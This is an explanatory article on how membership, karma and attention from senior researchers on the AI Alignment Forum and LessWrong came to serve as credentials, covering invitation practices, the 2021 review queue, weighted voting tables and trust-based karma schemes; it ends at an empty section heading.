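# Alignment Forum membership, karma and citation by senior researchers as credentials

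## What was the Alignment Forum, and what gap did it fill?

The AI Alignment Forum is a website for technical research on AI alignment. It opened on 29 October 2018. Its administrators invite members, and only members can post there without review. Lightcone Infrastructure built the forum and also runs LessWrong, an older discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence that is open to newcomers. The two sites share their code, accounts and database, and everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong. Many people who wanted to work on alignment had no relevant degree and no published papers, and a record on the forum came to partly substitute for these credentials.

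AI alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intended. LaVictoire (2015), in *Welcome, new contributors*, described the worry that a system will settle on some proxy for the real goal, and that this does more damage the more capable the system is. A commenter on *New forum for MIRI research*, a LessWrong announcement from the same year, gave the everyday example of a recommendation engine that shows whisky adverts to alcoholics. Much of the alignment work of the 2010s, though, concerned far more powerful machines that nobody had built. This work used mathematics and argument to address questions such as how a program should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved, or how to design a program that does not resist correction.

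Work like that is hard for an outsider to judge. A credential is a sign of competence that lets outsiders trust a researcher without judging the work themselves. People who rely on one can mistakenly accept a weak researcher or reject a good one.

A hypothetical funder has 100 applicants, 20 of whom would do good work, and no time to read what they have written. If it funds only the 25 who hold a certain credential, and 15 of those are good, it accepts 10 weak researchers and refuses 5 good ones. If it instead uses a stricter credential, which only 10 applicants hold, 9 of them good, it accepts 1 weak researcher but refuses 11 good ones. Which credential is better depends on how bad a wasted grant is compared with a lost researcher. The funder is also much more likely to learn about the weak researchers it accepted, because somebody eventually notices their disappointing projects, while the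 good researchers it refused mostly go and do something else.

### Why universities and conferences left a gap

In computer science, acceptance at a major conference is the main way to certify a paper's quality. Some time after the Alignment Forum opened, a LessWrong post, *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, set off a long discussion of whether the field needed its own venue. One commenter said bluntly that the main purpose of venues is to certify the quality of work, which helps the careers of the people who did it. That only works if the venue already has prestige. An AI safety paper at NeurIPS or AAAI, two of the big AI conferences, counted as a credential, but one in the journal *Futures* or the specialist journal on artificial general intelligence (AGI) did not. Another commenter had heard safety researchers dismiss a paper as probably not worth reading because it had appeared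 in the AGI journal.

Some of the field's best-known work was a poor fit for the prestigious venues. The post's two examples are *Logical Induction*, a long mathematical paper on reasoning under uncertainty about logic, and *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which argues that training can produce a system with an objective different from the one its designers trained it on. Neither offers a method that beats earlier ones on a benchmark, which is what machine learning reviewers usually look for. If such a paper did get in, reviewers would probably focus on its value to machine learning and pay little attention to whether it helped with alignment.

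I think the gap was probably wider for people than for papers. For finished papers, it was perhaps not very big. The commenter who described venues as certifiers guessed that only about two great papers a year were failing to get into top venues. About ten alignment papers had got in the previous year, and several conferences had added safety keywords that steered submissions towards friendlier reviewers. These are one person's estimates, and the commenter admitted that authors felt some pressure to make their research more conventional. The estimates also count only papers, and a person whose best work consisted of a few arguments, a half-finished proof and a sharp criticism of somebody else's research plan had nothing to submit to NeurIPS.

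One reader of the same post doubted that the gap would ever close. This reader argued that researchers motivated by worry about catastrophe often picked a topic because universities were neglecting it, and would move on to another once it gained academic prestige. On this view, there will always be some alignment work that academia is not yet ready to certify.

Degrees were no more help, because although a student could write a computer science thesis on alignment under a sympathetic supervisor, the degree would mainly be evidence of competence in computer science. The commenter with the estimates thought a journal should wait until about six tenured and well-regarded professors wanted to edit it, and expected that to take at least another year and a half. The post's author doubted that the field had enough settled material for a textbook. In *Review AI Alignment posts*, a member of the LessWrong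 team gave a related reason for hesitating to set up an official review process. They described alignment as "preparadigmatic", meaning that its researchers did not yet agree on the basic problems and methods, which makes it hard to agree on what good work looks like.

That difficulty applies to any credential in the field, including those a forum produces, and it has lasted. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) still saw work that suited neither the existing journals nor the machine learning conferences when they announced plans for a dedicated journal in *An Alignment Journal*. According to a second post about the journal, traditional journals lack knowledge of the alignment literature, and conferences favour short-term gains in capability over conceptual understanding.

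### The forum of 2015

The Alignment Forum had a smaller predecessor, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the mathematical side of alignment, opened it to the public in March 2015. A small group had already been posting there for several months, according to MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015). Many of them came from a closed email group on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and others had written about decision theory on LessWrong.

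A forum separate from LessWrong was needed partly because of the other topics discussed there. *New forum for MIRI research* explained that when MIRI's supporters sent academics to LessWrong to read about decision theory, the academics wondered why people on the same site were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter.

Membership was at first by invitation only. Before opening the site more widely, the administrators planned a tiered system modelled on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians. An outsider could sign up with a Facebook account and submit a link to something on another site, such as a personal blog. At first only members could see the link. One Like from a member let members reply to it, and a second Like made it visible to everybody. Administrators would then give posting rights to outsiders who had submitted good original work. They expected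 to change the details as the site grew, but the principle that members' votes decide whether others see an outsider's work predated the Alignment Forum by three years.

Those insiders had fairly specific interests. LaVictoire's welcome post classed general philosophy of mind and "non-technical philosophizing" as off-topic, along with general advances in AI and machine learning unless an author tied them to MIRI's research mission. One LessWrong reader found it absurd that a forum on AI safety should exclude artificial intelligence, and said they would not take part. A MIRI researcher replied that a post on whether deep learning systems can learn human values would be welcome, but one on how well they perform at standard tasks would not. The reply is reasonable, but the reader's objection also had merit, because approval on this forum meant approval from people who mostly shared one research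 programme, and a capable engineer with a different view of the problem had little chance to earn it.

### The beta and the launch

By 2018 the old site had become difficult to maintain, awkward for new researchers to join, and too narrow. Arnold (2018), in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, described MIRI's approach as one paradigm among several and wanted researchers from the others in the same conversation. After several months of talks between the two teams, the LessWrong developers adapted their code for a new site and announced its beta version on 10 July 2018. The EA Forum, a related discussion site, gives the same date in its reference entry *AI Alignment Forum*.

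Arnold said the field needed a "semi-private forum". A few administrators would invite members, and only members could comment on the new site. Every post would also go to LessWrong, where anyone could comment. Karma is the score that readers' votes give to a post and its author. Members would have a separate karma total, to better reflect what technical researchers thought.

A LessWrong user immediately objected to "even more explicit status stratification" on the site and asked the developers to at least hide the marks that set approved people apart. But those marks could serve as credentials only because they were visible to people outside the membership, such as funders and employers.

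The full launch followed on 29 October. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, said that the new site would replace MIRI's forum, whose posts the team had imported and whose web addresses it would redirect. He gave the old forum's age as two years, but it was more than three and a half according to MIRI's announcement. The team had arranged three introductory series of posts for beginners, starting with *Embedded Agency*, and planned to release about a post a day.

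The new site had roughly 50 to 100 members, about the same as the founders' estimate of how many people worked in the field. Most members came from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and a few university centres and their collaborators. In a survey of people invited to the beta, 34 respondents rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how much they wanted to read different kinds of post. New theory in the style of MIRI or the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley averaged 4.4, and machine learning work in the style of OpenAI or DeepMind averaged 4.2, so the broader scope had support. Typical forecasting of when advanced AI would arrive averaged only 2.2.

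The Alignment Forum's connection to LessWrong gave newcomers a way to take part. An outsider could comment on an Alignment Forum post from LessWrong, and a member who thought the comment was good could promote it so that it appeared on both sites. Habryka told people who wanted to do alignment research that commenting this way was the best place to start. Established researchers could read the Alignment Forum alone and see only what other members had written or promoted. Few of the invitees seem to have minded the connection. When a survey asked whether it would make them contribute more or less, only one of the 34 said less, and the median answer was that it made no difference. However, invitees who disliked LessWrong may not have answered the survey.

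### Why the founders chose a forum over a journal

The founders wrote in their launch FAQ that twenty years earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal. With the internet available, they thought a forum could provide faster and more comprehensive peer review. The EA Forum entry quotes their hope that this would help the field form "a good set of standards and methodologies".

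Publishing on a forum is faster than publishing in a journal. A journal editor finds two or three reviewers, waits weeks or months for their reports, and publishes the paper if the reports are good. A forum member publishes first, can receive criticism the same afternoon, and can answer it or correct the post while people are still reading. Later writers can link directly to the post or to a single comment beneath it, so readers can follow an argument from one to the next.

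"More comprehensive" is a bolder claim. It is based on the fact that any member can comment or vote, so judgement does not depend on two or three people chosen by an editor. But forum members, unlike an editor's reviewers, have not agreed to read the paper. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* says that posts on the Alignment Forum rarely got feedback as deep as a proper review. Whether forum approval could replace such a review remained in dispute.

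A journal's acceptance is a single decision that an author can put on a CV and a stranger can understand. A forum instead leaves a public record around a person's name, and funders, employers and mentors have to judge competence from it themselves. Three parts of that record came to serve as credentials. Membership showed that an administrator had thought someone worth admitting. Karma added up the votes of many readers, most of whom explained nothing. A citation, link or serious reply from an established researcher was attention from one identifiable person whose judgement others in the field already trusted.

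## Who could become a member, and what did membership allow?

Members of the Alignment Forum could post and comment without review, and could promote other people's LessWrong posts and comments to the forum. In the forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), the administrators still put membership at about 50 to 100 people and warned that it would not grow quickly.

### What people could do without membership

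Non-members could take part through LessWrong. Once someone promoted one of their posts or comments to the Alignment Forum, they could reply there to comments on the promoted work and vote on what others had written. A single promotion was enough to start voting, as one of the developers explained below the forum's 2018 launch FAQ. The rules in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* had already separated voting from posting. A non-member could therefore vote and collect karma on the forum for years while still needing approval for each new post.

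Any member could promote a LessWrong comment, and the software did so automatically when a member replied to it on the Alignment Forum. For at least a while, only some members could promote posts, although Habryka had written at the launch that members could promote any post or comment. When one user complained that the choice of posts looked haphazard, an administrator named eight people who could move a non-member's post across. Other members could only suggest posts, and a single administrator usually handled the suggestions and had the final say.

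The eight included Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI, and Rohin Shah, who was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI when the forum opened. The founders wrote in the launch FAQ that MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center would each supply a moderator with the power to invite members, because researchers there knew the field better than the people who built the site. By 2021 an independent board, with representatives of the major alignment organisations and some unaffiliated members, oversaw major decisions about the forum. An invitation was therefore a judgement by a fairly small group, though one that extended beyond MIRI, whose research programme had dominated the 2015 forum.

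### How people got an invitation

The founding members were admitted because of work they were already doing elsewhere. People who came later had roughly three ways to join.

The official advice was to write a lot of good alignment material on LessWrong and wait. Habryka wrote in the launch post that if members often promoted someone's writing and gave it a significant amount of karma, the software would automatically recommend that person to the moderators, who would decide whether to admit them. The administrators did not mention this automatic recommendation in the 2021 FAQ. They wrote that they watched activity on both sites and might well offer membership to someone whose contributions kept getting promoted.

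An administrator took over this work just after a period in which nobody was paying active attention to promotions or new members. The administrator expected to read a candidate's comments on Alignment Forum posts and ask, "would I reliably promote content like this?", but found it hard to say what made a comment helpful or insightful. A newly approved user had to ask the administrator the reason for the approval, because other people wanted to know what it took to become a member and the user could not tell them.

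The same administrator would also approve somebody whose name they recognized from alignment work, if they thought the work was good. This suited researchers who published elsewhere and did not want to build up a record of LessWrong comments, but it depended heavily on which work the administrator had read.

People could also become members by attending an event whose participants the administrators thought should have access. The known example is the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, whose participants spent a day writing blog posts for the forum. According to an organiser, the aim was to get them used to turning an idea into a post. On the day the beta opened in July 2018, the fellows published so many posts at once that readers complained they could not keep up. Before a later writing day, an administrator reviewed a pile of old applications and approved three or four people.

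That is hard to reconcile with the 2021 FAQ, in which the administrators reserved direct participation for "deeply established researchers". Somebody practising how to write up an idea is not usually one. The standard may have risen after the early years, or the administrators may have made exceptions for people they had met. Either way, they could have admitted two members on very different evidence, and a funder couldn't tell from membership alone which kind of evidence it was.

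By 2021 the written standard for membership was high. In the FAQ, a hypothetical reader assumed that working professionally on alignment was enough, and the administrators answered, "Maybe but not definitely!" They added that the bar was higher than professional work, even for people doing really great work. They were likely to offer membership only after several existing members were excited to see a person's work. Until then, the person could submit material and wait for a decision.

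Because of this rule, not being a member meant very little. A funder who rejected every non-member would have turned down people whom OpenAI or DeepMind already paid to do alignment research. The rule also favoured people whose work members were likely to come across. Suppose one candidate has three good conference papers and has never used LessWrong, while another has no papers but has spent a year writing sharp comments on members' posts. The second has had many more chances to excite several members, even if the first is the better researcher.

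### What happened to applications

The site also had an application form, which misled many people about how the system worked. In the launch FAQ, the founders invited regular LessWrong contributors and full-time researchers in neighbouring fields to describe their work on it. Applicants normally expect a yes or a no, but the administrators did not treat the form that way. One doctoral student applied three times without getting a reply.

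The student's complaint, *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), drew a long reply from an administrator, who explained that the team added members in occasional rounds of invitations that it initiated itself. It kept applications to consider in the next round, and the administrator thought "information submission" might have been a better name for them. The form included a warning that the forum accepted very few new members and advice to post on LessWrong, but no notice that applicants would not get a reply.

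The administrator said that for a borderline candidate, the team would probably look for references and ask other people in the field whether they had found the person's work valuable. University departments make appointments in a similar way, and it is a sensible way to judge research that is hard to measure. But membership therefore depended partly on the opinions of established researchers. A funder who treated a membership and a warm reference from one of those researchers as separate evidence might have been counting the same opinion twice.

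The explanation also included a criterion stricter than any on the form. The team basically never invited anyone it did not already trust a great deal and who lacked a long record of good alignment work. The student reasonably replied that without an acceptance rate or examples of successful records, outsiders could not tell how high the standard was.

### Was a member really a curator?

The administrators defended the high bar for membership by pointing out that members could promote other people's posts. A member with bad judgement could therefore fill the site with bad posts, far beyond the few that a bad author could write alone. For this reason, an administrator in the 2021 discussion compared a member to a curator rather than an author, and later to a conference reviewer or journal editor. On this comparison, a researcher who complained about not being a member was like one who complained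 about not being on the programme committee when they really needed a way to submit a paper.

The administrator added that most people with posts on the Alignment Forum were not members, and the published figures make this plausible. According to the 2021 FAQ, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. If "several hundred" means 300, and 100 members had all contributed something, then 200 of the contributors were not members. This estimate does not prove the administrator's claim, because it includes people who only commented, but it suggests that readers should not have assumed that an unfamiliar name on the forum belonged to a member.

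The comparison with curators is weaker for what members actually did. One member in the same discussion was surprised to hear promotion described as part of the job. This member had occasionally promoted a comment and sometimes used the button to suggest a post, but had never promoted anybody else's post. The administrator then conceded that promotion was very "heavy-tailed", with a few users doing almost all of it and most doing very little. Another experienced user had not known that LessWrong comments were regularly promoted. Even one of the eight people who could move posts described their own promotions as pretty haphazard, and was not sure they had ever promoted a post they did not know about before it was published.

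The administrator answered that every member could promote a great deal if they chose to, so the team still had to be careful. That is a fair reason for a high bar, but it does not make most members curators comparable to conference reviewers, who have to read papers and judge them. Most members seem to have used their membership mainly to post and comment.

The test for membership also didn't match the power that came with it. The administrator who read through candidates' comments was checking whether they wrote well, which is a related but separate skill from recognising good work by other people. The advice to newcomers was all about producing content. It is reasonable to infer from someone's membership that an administrator thought highly of their writing or research, but much more speculative to infer that they had shown good judgement about other people's.

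### Why the team kept the forum closed

The team restricted participation mainly because researchers had asked for it. When the founders consulted researchers before setting up the site, almost all of them said they would not take part in an open online forum because nearly all such forums were of such low quality. The administrator who recalled this in 2021 thought the restriction gave the site almost all of its value to those researchers, because they could trust that whatever they saw there was worth their time and could send a colleague a link without worrying about what appeared below the post.

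The filter was bound to miss some good work, and a note attached to the 2021 FAQ accepted "some false negatives" in exchange for showing researchers only what they would want to read. The stricter credential in the earlier funder example involves the same trade, except that the forum's administrators were protecting readers' attention rather than money. Those readers lose little when a good post stays on LessWrong, but its author can lose much more if a funder or employer later treats the lack of promotion as a negative judgment.

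It is hard to know how much weight to give the founders' consultation. The evidence for it is an administrator's recollection about three years later, and people who say they would never use an open forum sometimes do. The same administrator said that many of the alignment researchers the team most wanted were already frequently checking LessWrong, which was open. That was one reason for joining the two sites, since earlier alignment forums had usually failed to attract enough regular users. The researchers may have been happy to read an open forum but reluctant to argue technical points on one.

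Someone who had helped design the system gave another reason to restrict membership: closing a forum is harder than opening it. If the administrators let everybody in and quality slowly fell, they would have to start removing people. The designer admitted that comments on LessWrong were pretty good, but worried that they might not stay that way.

The designer also said that the criteria were opaque and unpredictable because it was difficult to know who was suitable. To make up for this, the designers had tried to make membership matter as little as possible, hoping that non-members would happily post on LessWrong and see their best work promoted. The designer thought this was obviously not working very well. Part of the reason may be that a scarce, visible mark of approval from respected people will matter to anybody who needs a credential, whatever its designers intended.

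### The review queue of August 2021

For the forum's first three years, non-members had no formal way to submit a post and get an answer. They published on LessWrong and hoped that someone with the power to promote the post would notice it. In August 2021 the team added a review queue, which let non-members post or comment directly on the Alignment Forum site. An administrator would accept or reject each submission within three days and give rejected authors an explanation of at least one sentence.

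The administrator in the membership discussion had argued against a queue a few months earlier. Authors might spend dozens of hours on a post, wait days without a reply or vote, and then learn that nobody would see it. Explaining every decision might take two or three full-time staff. The administrator had also considered a trial period for newcomers, but people consulted at the founding expected anyone who lost access when it ended to feel disappointed or angry.

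The team's version avoided the worst of these problems because every submission went up on LessWrong immediately, regardless of the administrators' later decision. Bloom told authors this in *AF Non Member Submission Success*, the message they saw after submitting. He said that the public could already read and comment on their work there, and that they could follow the pending submission on their profile page. Rejected authors still had a published post and perhaps some useful criticism. Keeping the explanation short limited the administrators' workload. The doctoral student had suggested much the same compromise, arguing that people would not resent a single sentence if they had been promised no more than that.

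Administrators could also watch how LessWrong readers responded to a post before deciding. They considered a post likely to be a good fit if several members were already discussing it. Authors known to members therefore still had an advantage, but the queue guaranteed that somebody would look at an unknown author's work. One user proposed that members review the queue, as users do on the programming site Stack Overflow, which would have made them curators in practice. The administrator preferred to have the team do this until it understood what problems came up.

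The queue probably mattered more to someone building a record than any change to the membership rules would have. It let them ask for a decision on a particular piece of work. Acceptance showed that an administrator had judged that piece suitable for the forum, but the author's next submission would still go through the same review.

### The rules in 2026

The official text has barely changed since. In 2026 the AI Alignment Forum still carried its 2021 FAQ, including the figure of 50 to 100 members and the statement that submitting had become easier "as of August 2021". Non-members who visited the site in August 2026 still saw a notice promising a decision within three days, but an old notice is weak evidence that administrators still met that deadline.

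Nobody seems to have maintained the page for some time. Readers had pointed out that its recommended introductions to the field were out of date and didn't cover interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. A team member agreed and offered to use any replacement paragraph someone sent in, but the 2026 text still listed the same four introductions.

The membership figure is also suspect, since it had not changed since the launch. Membership could have doubled and stayed within the stated range, and after eight years the true number could well be outside it.

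If the figure is anywhere near right, though, membership became much more exclusive without any change in the rules. The founders estimated that at launch there was roughly one membership for each person in the field. The field then grew a great deal, so although a researcher without membership was somewhat unusual in 2018, most people in the field must have been non-members a few years later.

An administrator acknowledged the growth and seemed uneasy about what it meant for the site. The forum dated from a time when almost everyone in alignment had read the Sequences, a long set of essays on rationality that shaped LessWrong's culture, and the team had never intended it as the central place for all alignment discussion. The administrator wished people in the field had another forum, and considered renaming this one, shutting it down and letting others fill the gap, or starting a broader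 one. The team did not shut it down, and Lightcone Infrastructure still listed it among its projects when it appealed for about $2 million to get through 2026.

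## How was karma worked out, and whose votes counted?

Karma was a weighted sum of votes. Readers could vote a post or comment up or down, and each vote moved its score by 1 to 16 points, depending on who cast it. An author's karma was the sum of the scores on everything they had written. Anyone with a LessWrong account could affect the LessWrong score, but only Alignment Forum members and people who had already had something promoted could affect the separate Alignment Forum score.

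### What a vote was worth

From the middle of 2018 LessWrong offered two kinds of vote. An ordinary vote took one click. To cast a strong vote, a reader held the mouse button down or tapped several times on a phone. LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, a reference page last updated in April 2024, gives the weights:

| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
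| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

A complete newcomer's strong vote was therefore worth no more than an ordinary one. Over most of the scale, each extra point of strength took about twice as much karma as the one before. Someone with 50,000 karma had 200 times as much as someone with 250, but their strong vote counted less than three times as much.

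Ordinary votes originally had one more level, worth 3 points, for users with at least 25,000 karma. The *EA Forum 2.0 Initial Announcement* described this rule in 2018, when the EA Forum moved to LessWrong's code. LessWrong removed the level in February 2020, and a user who read the site's code confirmed in *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* that ordinary votes no longer reached 3 points.

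The developers weighted votes to give people who knew the site more say. One of them argued that on most of the internet, new users who arrive when something becomes popular dominate the voting, which makes the results very hard to interpret. Another, whose own strong vote was worth between 5 and 8 points, was happy for the site's most important contributors to have strong votes worth 10 to 15, reasoning that helping to build the site was a smaller contribution than inventing a new decision theory.

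Users disagreed about how much more voting power insiders should have. One commenter in the discussion of strong votes was appalled that insiders could have up to 16 times the voting power of outsiders. In *Revisiting the karma system*, a 2022 discussion on the EA Forum, Stefan Schubert wanted a bigger gap because he found the opinions of the best-informed users much more informative. This is a good argument if karma identifies the best-informed users, but people earned karma by writing things that others liked, so, as with membership, skill at writing was treated as evidence of skill at judging.

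LessWrong also set no limit on how often people could cast strong votes, relying instead on good faith and the slight inconvenience of holding down the button. A critic pointed out that this gave the most influence to people who ignored the unwritten rule of restraint. In *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), the developers said they intended to make strong votes weaker the more often a person used them, but the 2024 table included no such adjustment. The problem remained on the EA Forum in 2025, when a user with a 9-point strong vote remarked in *Vote power should scale with karma* that someone with 100 karma could have more influence by strong-voting much more often. At 3 points per strong vote, that person would need to cast just over three times as many.

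Some of the people with the heaviest votes seem to have been reluctant to use them. One told the developers that when a high-karma user cast a strong vote, the size of the change in score revealed who had cast it, and suggested capping everyone's strong vote at about 5. Another experienced user almost never cast strong votes and thought, from looking at scores, that other high-karma users rarely did either. If that was typical, senior users had less influence in practice than the table suggests.

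### Two scores for the same post

On LessWrong, each post, comment and user had a main score that combined karma from both sites, with a smaller Alignment Forum score beside it. The Alignment Forum showed only its own score.

Members' votes changed both the main score and the Alignment Forum (AF) score. An administrator explained in *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum* that a member's votes "also convey AF karma". Readers without voting rights on the forum could vote on the LessWrong copy of a post, but their votes changed only the main score.

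A vote's weight in the Alignment Forum score depended on the voter's Alignment Forum karma. The developers published only one table of weights, so the same thresholds presumably applied to both the main score and the Alignment Forum score. Suppose somebody has earned 30,000 karma on LessWrong with essays about psychology and economics, and an administrator invites them to join the forum. Their strong vote adds 10 points to a post's main score, but only 1 point to its Alignment Forum score until they earn some karma there.

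This protected the second score from people who were popular for other reasons. It also gave the most weight to people whose work the existing voters liked. One user who went through the member list thought it represented a particular viewpoint much better than it represented the field. If so, a high Alignment Forum score, much like approval on the 2015 forum, mostly showed that people with that viewpoint approved.

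### Ten newcomers and two regulars

Suppose two unknown authors each publish a post on LessWrong, and somebody promotes both posts to the Alignment Forum. Ten new readers give one post an ordinary upvote. Each of them has under 1,000 karma and has had nothing promoted. Two long-standing users give the other post a strong upvote. Each of them has 10,000 karma on LessWrong and, if they are Alignment Forum members, 1,000 there.

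| Votes received | LessWrong score | Alignment Forum score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary votes from new readers | 10 × 1 = 10 | 0 |
| Two strong votes from long-standing members | 2 × 9 = 18 | 2 × 6 = 12 |
| Two strong votes from long-standing users with no forum vote | 2 × 9 = 18 | 0 |

The figures leave out the author's own vote. In July 2018 a post on LessWrong started with a strong vote from its author, worth 1 point for a newcomer and 9 for someone with 10,000 karma. The author with 10,000 karma therefore started with nearly as many points as the newcomer got from ten satisfied readers. Comments had worked the same way, and one user complained that a typical comment's score depended much more on who had written it than on what anyone else thought of it. By July the developers had changed the default for comments to an ordinary vote.

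On LessWrong, the unknown author with ten new readers could close the gap with eight more. On the Alignment Forum, a thousand more would make no difference, and two enthusiastic members counted for more than any number of newcomers. An author who wanted a record there needed to write about things that members cared about, in a way that members would notice.

A funder would also struggle to interpret the second author's 12 points. They might come from two people who loved the post, or from six members with at least 1,000 forum karma who each thought it was decent and clicked once. The vote count that LessWrong showed when readers hovered over a score might not have helped. *Vote counting bug* reported that the count on an Alignment Forum post seemed to be the number of LessWrong votes. If all twelve voters in the example had upvoted one post, the forum would have shown a score of 12 from 12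 votes, even though two people had supplied all the points. A funder would naturally have concluded that a dozen researchers mildly approved.

### Why a total is hard to read

An author's karma kept adding up, so people who wrote a lot had an advantage. Someone who writes 400 comments averaging 3 points ends up with 1,200 karma, while someone who writes four substantial posts averaging 150 points has 600. Having passed 1,000, the commenter also gets an ordinary vote worth twice as much as the other writer's. The user who opened *Revisiting the karma system* had a strong vote worth 5 points, and was close to 6, after fewer than a dozen posts, and thought this was too much power.

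Schubert agreed in the same discussion that the system over-rewarded quantity, but acknowledged that it wasn't easy to improve. Another participant suggested considering the average vote per post or comment. That would help distinguish the two people above, but it would discourage useful small contributions. A researcher with a high average would have a reason not to answer a beginner's question under an old post, because the reply might get only 2 points and lower the average.

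Comparisons between years are also unreliable. The user who opened the 2022 discussion complained of substantial karma inflation on the EA Forum, which strongly favoured recent posts. LessWrong used the same kind of arithmetic, so the same thing would happen there as it grew. More readers meant more votes, and regular users' votes counted for more as they accumulated karma. A post gets 20 points from the ordinary upvotes of 20 readers who each have 900 karma. A few years later, those readers might all have more than 1,000 karma, and their ordinary upvotes would give a post 40 points.

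The voting rules changed too. LessWrong's developers had imported posts from an older version of the site that used a different voting scheme, and readers could still vote on them. One user asked the team to freeze the old scores so that opinionated archive readers would not gradually distort them. Another later tried to remove authors' votes for their own work from past scores, but could not find a full timeline of the rule changes. A funder comparing a 2019 post with a 2023 post would do better to compare each score with those of other posts from the same month than to compare the two scores directly.

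Readership also affected karma within a single month. *Improving on the Karma System*, a 2021 LessWrong post, illustrated this with the 2020 American election, in which Joe Biden received more votes than any politician before him, largely because there were more voters and turnout was high. On a research forum, the effect favours accessible posts, because they have more readers than technical ones. If 1,000 people read an introductory essay and 5 per cent give it an ordinary one-point upvote, it gets 50 points. If 60 people can follow a difficult proof and half of them upvote it, the proof gets only 30, even though a much larger share of its readers upvoted it.

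One LessWrong developer wrote that if people simply voted on how good they thought each comment was, the total would depend more on how many had seen it than on its quality. The developer was defending some users' habit of voting towards the score they thought a comment deserved. If 100 identical readers see a good comment and a great one, and upvote everything they like, both comments get 100 points. If they stop upvoting the good comment once it has 33 points, the scores show which is better. Somebody objected that this defeated the whole purpose of voting. It does at least make scores harder to interpret, because 33 points could mean that only 33 people liked the comment, or that 100 did and most decided it had enough points.

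Adding up the votes also hid disagreement. A post with 30 upvotes and 28 downvotes of equal weight had the same score as one with 2 upvotes, although readers had disagreed about the first and mostly ignored the second. *Improving on the Karma System* also raised the concern that readers who skim have much more influence over what gets rewarded, because they can vote on dozens of posts in the time a careful reader takes to think through one. This gives authors a reason to write posts that please at a glance, which is a poor incentive in a field where important errors can be buried in the middle of a proof.

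### Separate votes for agreement

A reader who upvoted a comment might mean that it was true, useful, well written or funny. Someone who thought a criticism was wrong but worth discussing had to choose between rewarding a mistake and discouraging a useful contribution. EA Forum users described this problem from the author's side, and one was tired of being downvoted for providing useful information in support of a conclusion that most people rejected.

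LessWrong and the EA Forum later added a second vote on comments, which let readers agree or disagree separately from the karma vote. Supporters expected that people would feel safer upvoting a comment for its quality or novelty if they could also register their disagreement, so unpopular but enlightening opinions would get somewhat more karma. The second score also worked as a small opinion poll on every comment.

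Separate agreement votes were probably most useful to someone trying to build a reputation by criticising established researchers. A stranger who sees a comment with high karma and a negative agreement score can infer that readers valued the criticism even though they did not accept it. Under the old system, the same comment might have ended up with karma near zero. But agreement votes could not correct for how many people had read something or how much its author had written, and readers could still give karma to whatever they agreed with.

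*Improving on the Karma System* had proposed a more radical separation. Readers would thank an author with one button and rate the quality of the work separately, with up to five stars. Moderators would carefully assess a sample of posts, and users whose ratings had been close to theirs would gain weight in future ratings. Writing popular posts would add no weight. This would have addressed the confusion between writing and judging, but it would also have made the moderators' taste the standard that everyone else tried to predict.

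### EigenKarma and the problem of whom to trust

Another approach gives more weight to votes from people whom trusted people trust. Habryka experimented with a system like this for LessWrong before 2019, adapting PageRank, Google's method of ranking a web page by the links it gets from other highly ranked pages. A user's trust score depends on upvotes from trusted users, whose scores are determined the same way. This definition is circular, but linear algebra can solve for the scores.

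A simplified version needs only three people. Ann gives all her upvotes to Ben. Ben divides his equally between Ann and Cat, and Cat gives all hers to Ann. If *A*, *B* and *C* are their shares of the total trust, then:

*A* = *B*/2 + *C*

*B* = *A*

*C* = *B*/2

The shares have to add up to 1, so Ann and Ben get 0.4 each and Cat gets 0.2. Ben's share is as large as Ann's, even though only Ann upvoted him, because all her upvotes went to him. If Dan joins and nobody has upvoted him, his trust is 0, so his upvotes count for nothing.

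Dan's position was one of Habryka's main worries. If new users had no voting power, the site would lose an easy way for them to take part. He also said that the number beside a post would no longer match individual votes neatly, since every new vote could change the weight of all the others, and that authors would find the number less rewarding. But he thought such a system would probably filter content better.

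In early 2023, a group of volunteers at Alignment Ecosystem Development was testing a version of karma called EigenKarma, which gave each reader a separate set of scores. When a reader upvotes someone, EigenKarma adds that person to the reader's network of trust and passes a little of the trust on to the people that person has upvoted. An author can therefore have a high score for one reader and none for another. Upvotes from fake accounts, even a million of them, don't raise a person's score for readers who don't trust those accounts.

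Its supporters thought this could help funders in particular. A grantmaker could start from a group of interpretability researchers and ask which applicants they trusted, directly or through others. If someone had worked in the field for two years and nobody in that network valued the results, the grantmaker would have a reason to look more closely. The proposal's author said this could not replace a proper investigation of an applicant, but might shorten it. The main advantage over Alignment Forum karma is that funders could choose whose judgement to start from, and try several starting points to see whether the answer changed.

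A mathematician who liked the idea worried about gatekeeping, groupthink and polarisation. Readers who upvote only people they already agree with will mostly see work their own circle approves of, and new authors whom nobody trusts yet cannot reach anyone. The mathematician also worried about privacy, because at that stage anyone could open a blank account, upvote one person, and see roughly whom that person trusted. One defender replied that tribalism already existed without such a system, and saw some benefit in keeping apart people who despised each other.

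That answer may be good enough for a social network, but it is a poor one for research funding, where an applicant from outside the circle may have an idea that everyone inside has missed. The Alignment Forum score had a similar weakness, since its voters also came from a limited group. A funder using EigenKarma could at least switch to a different circle, but under the forum's system an applicant had to win over the circle the administrators had chosen.

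## How did posts come to be curated or chosen in the annual review?

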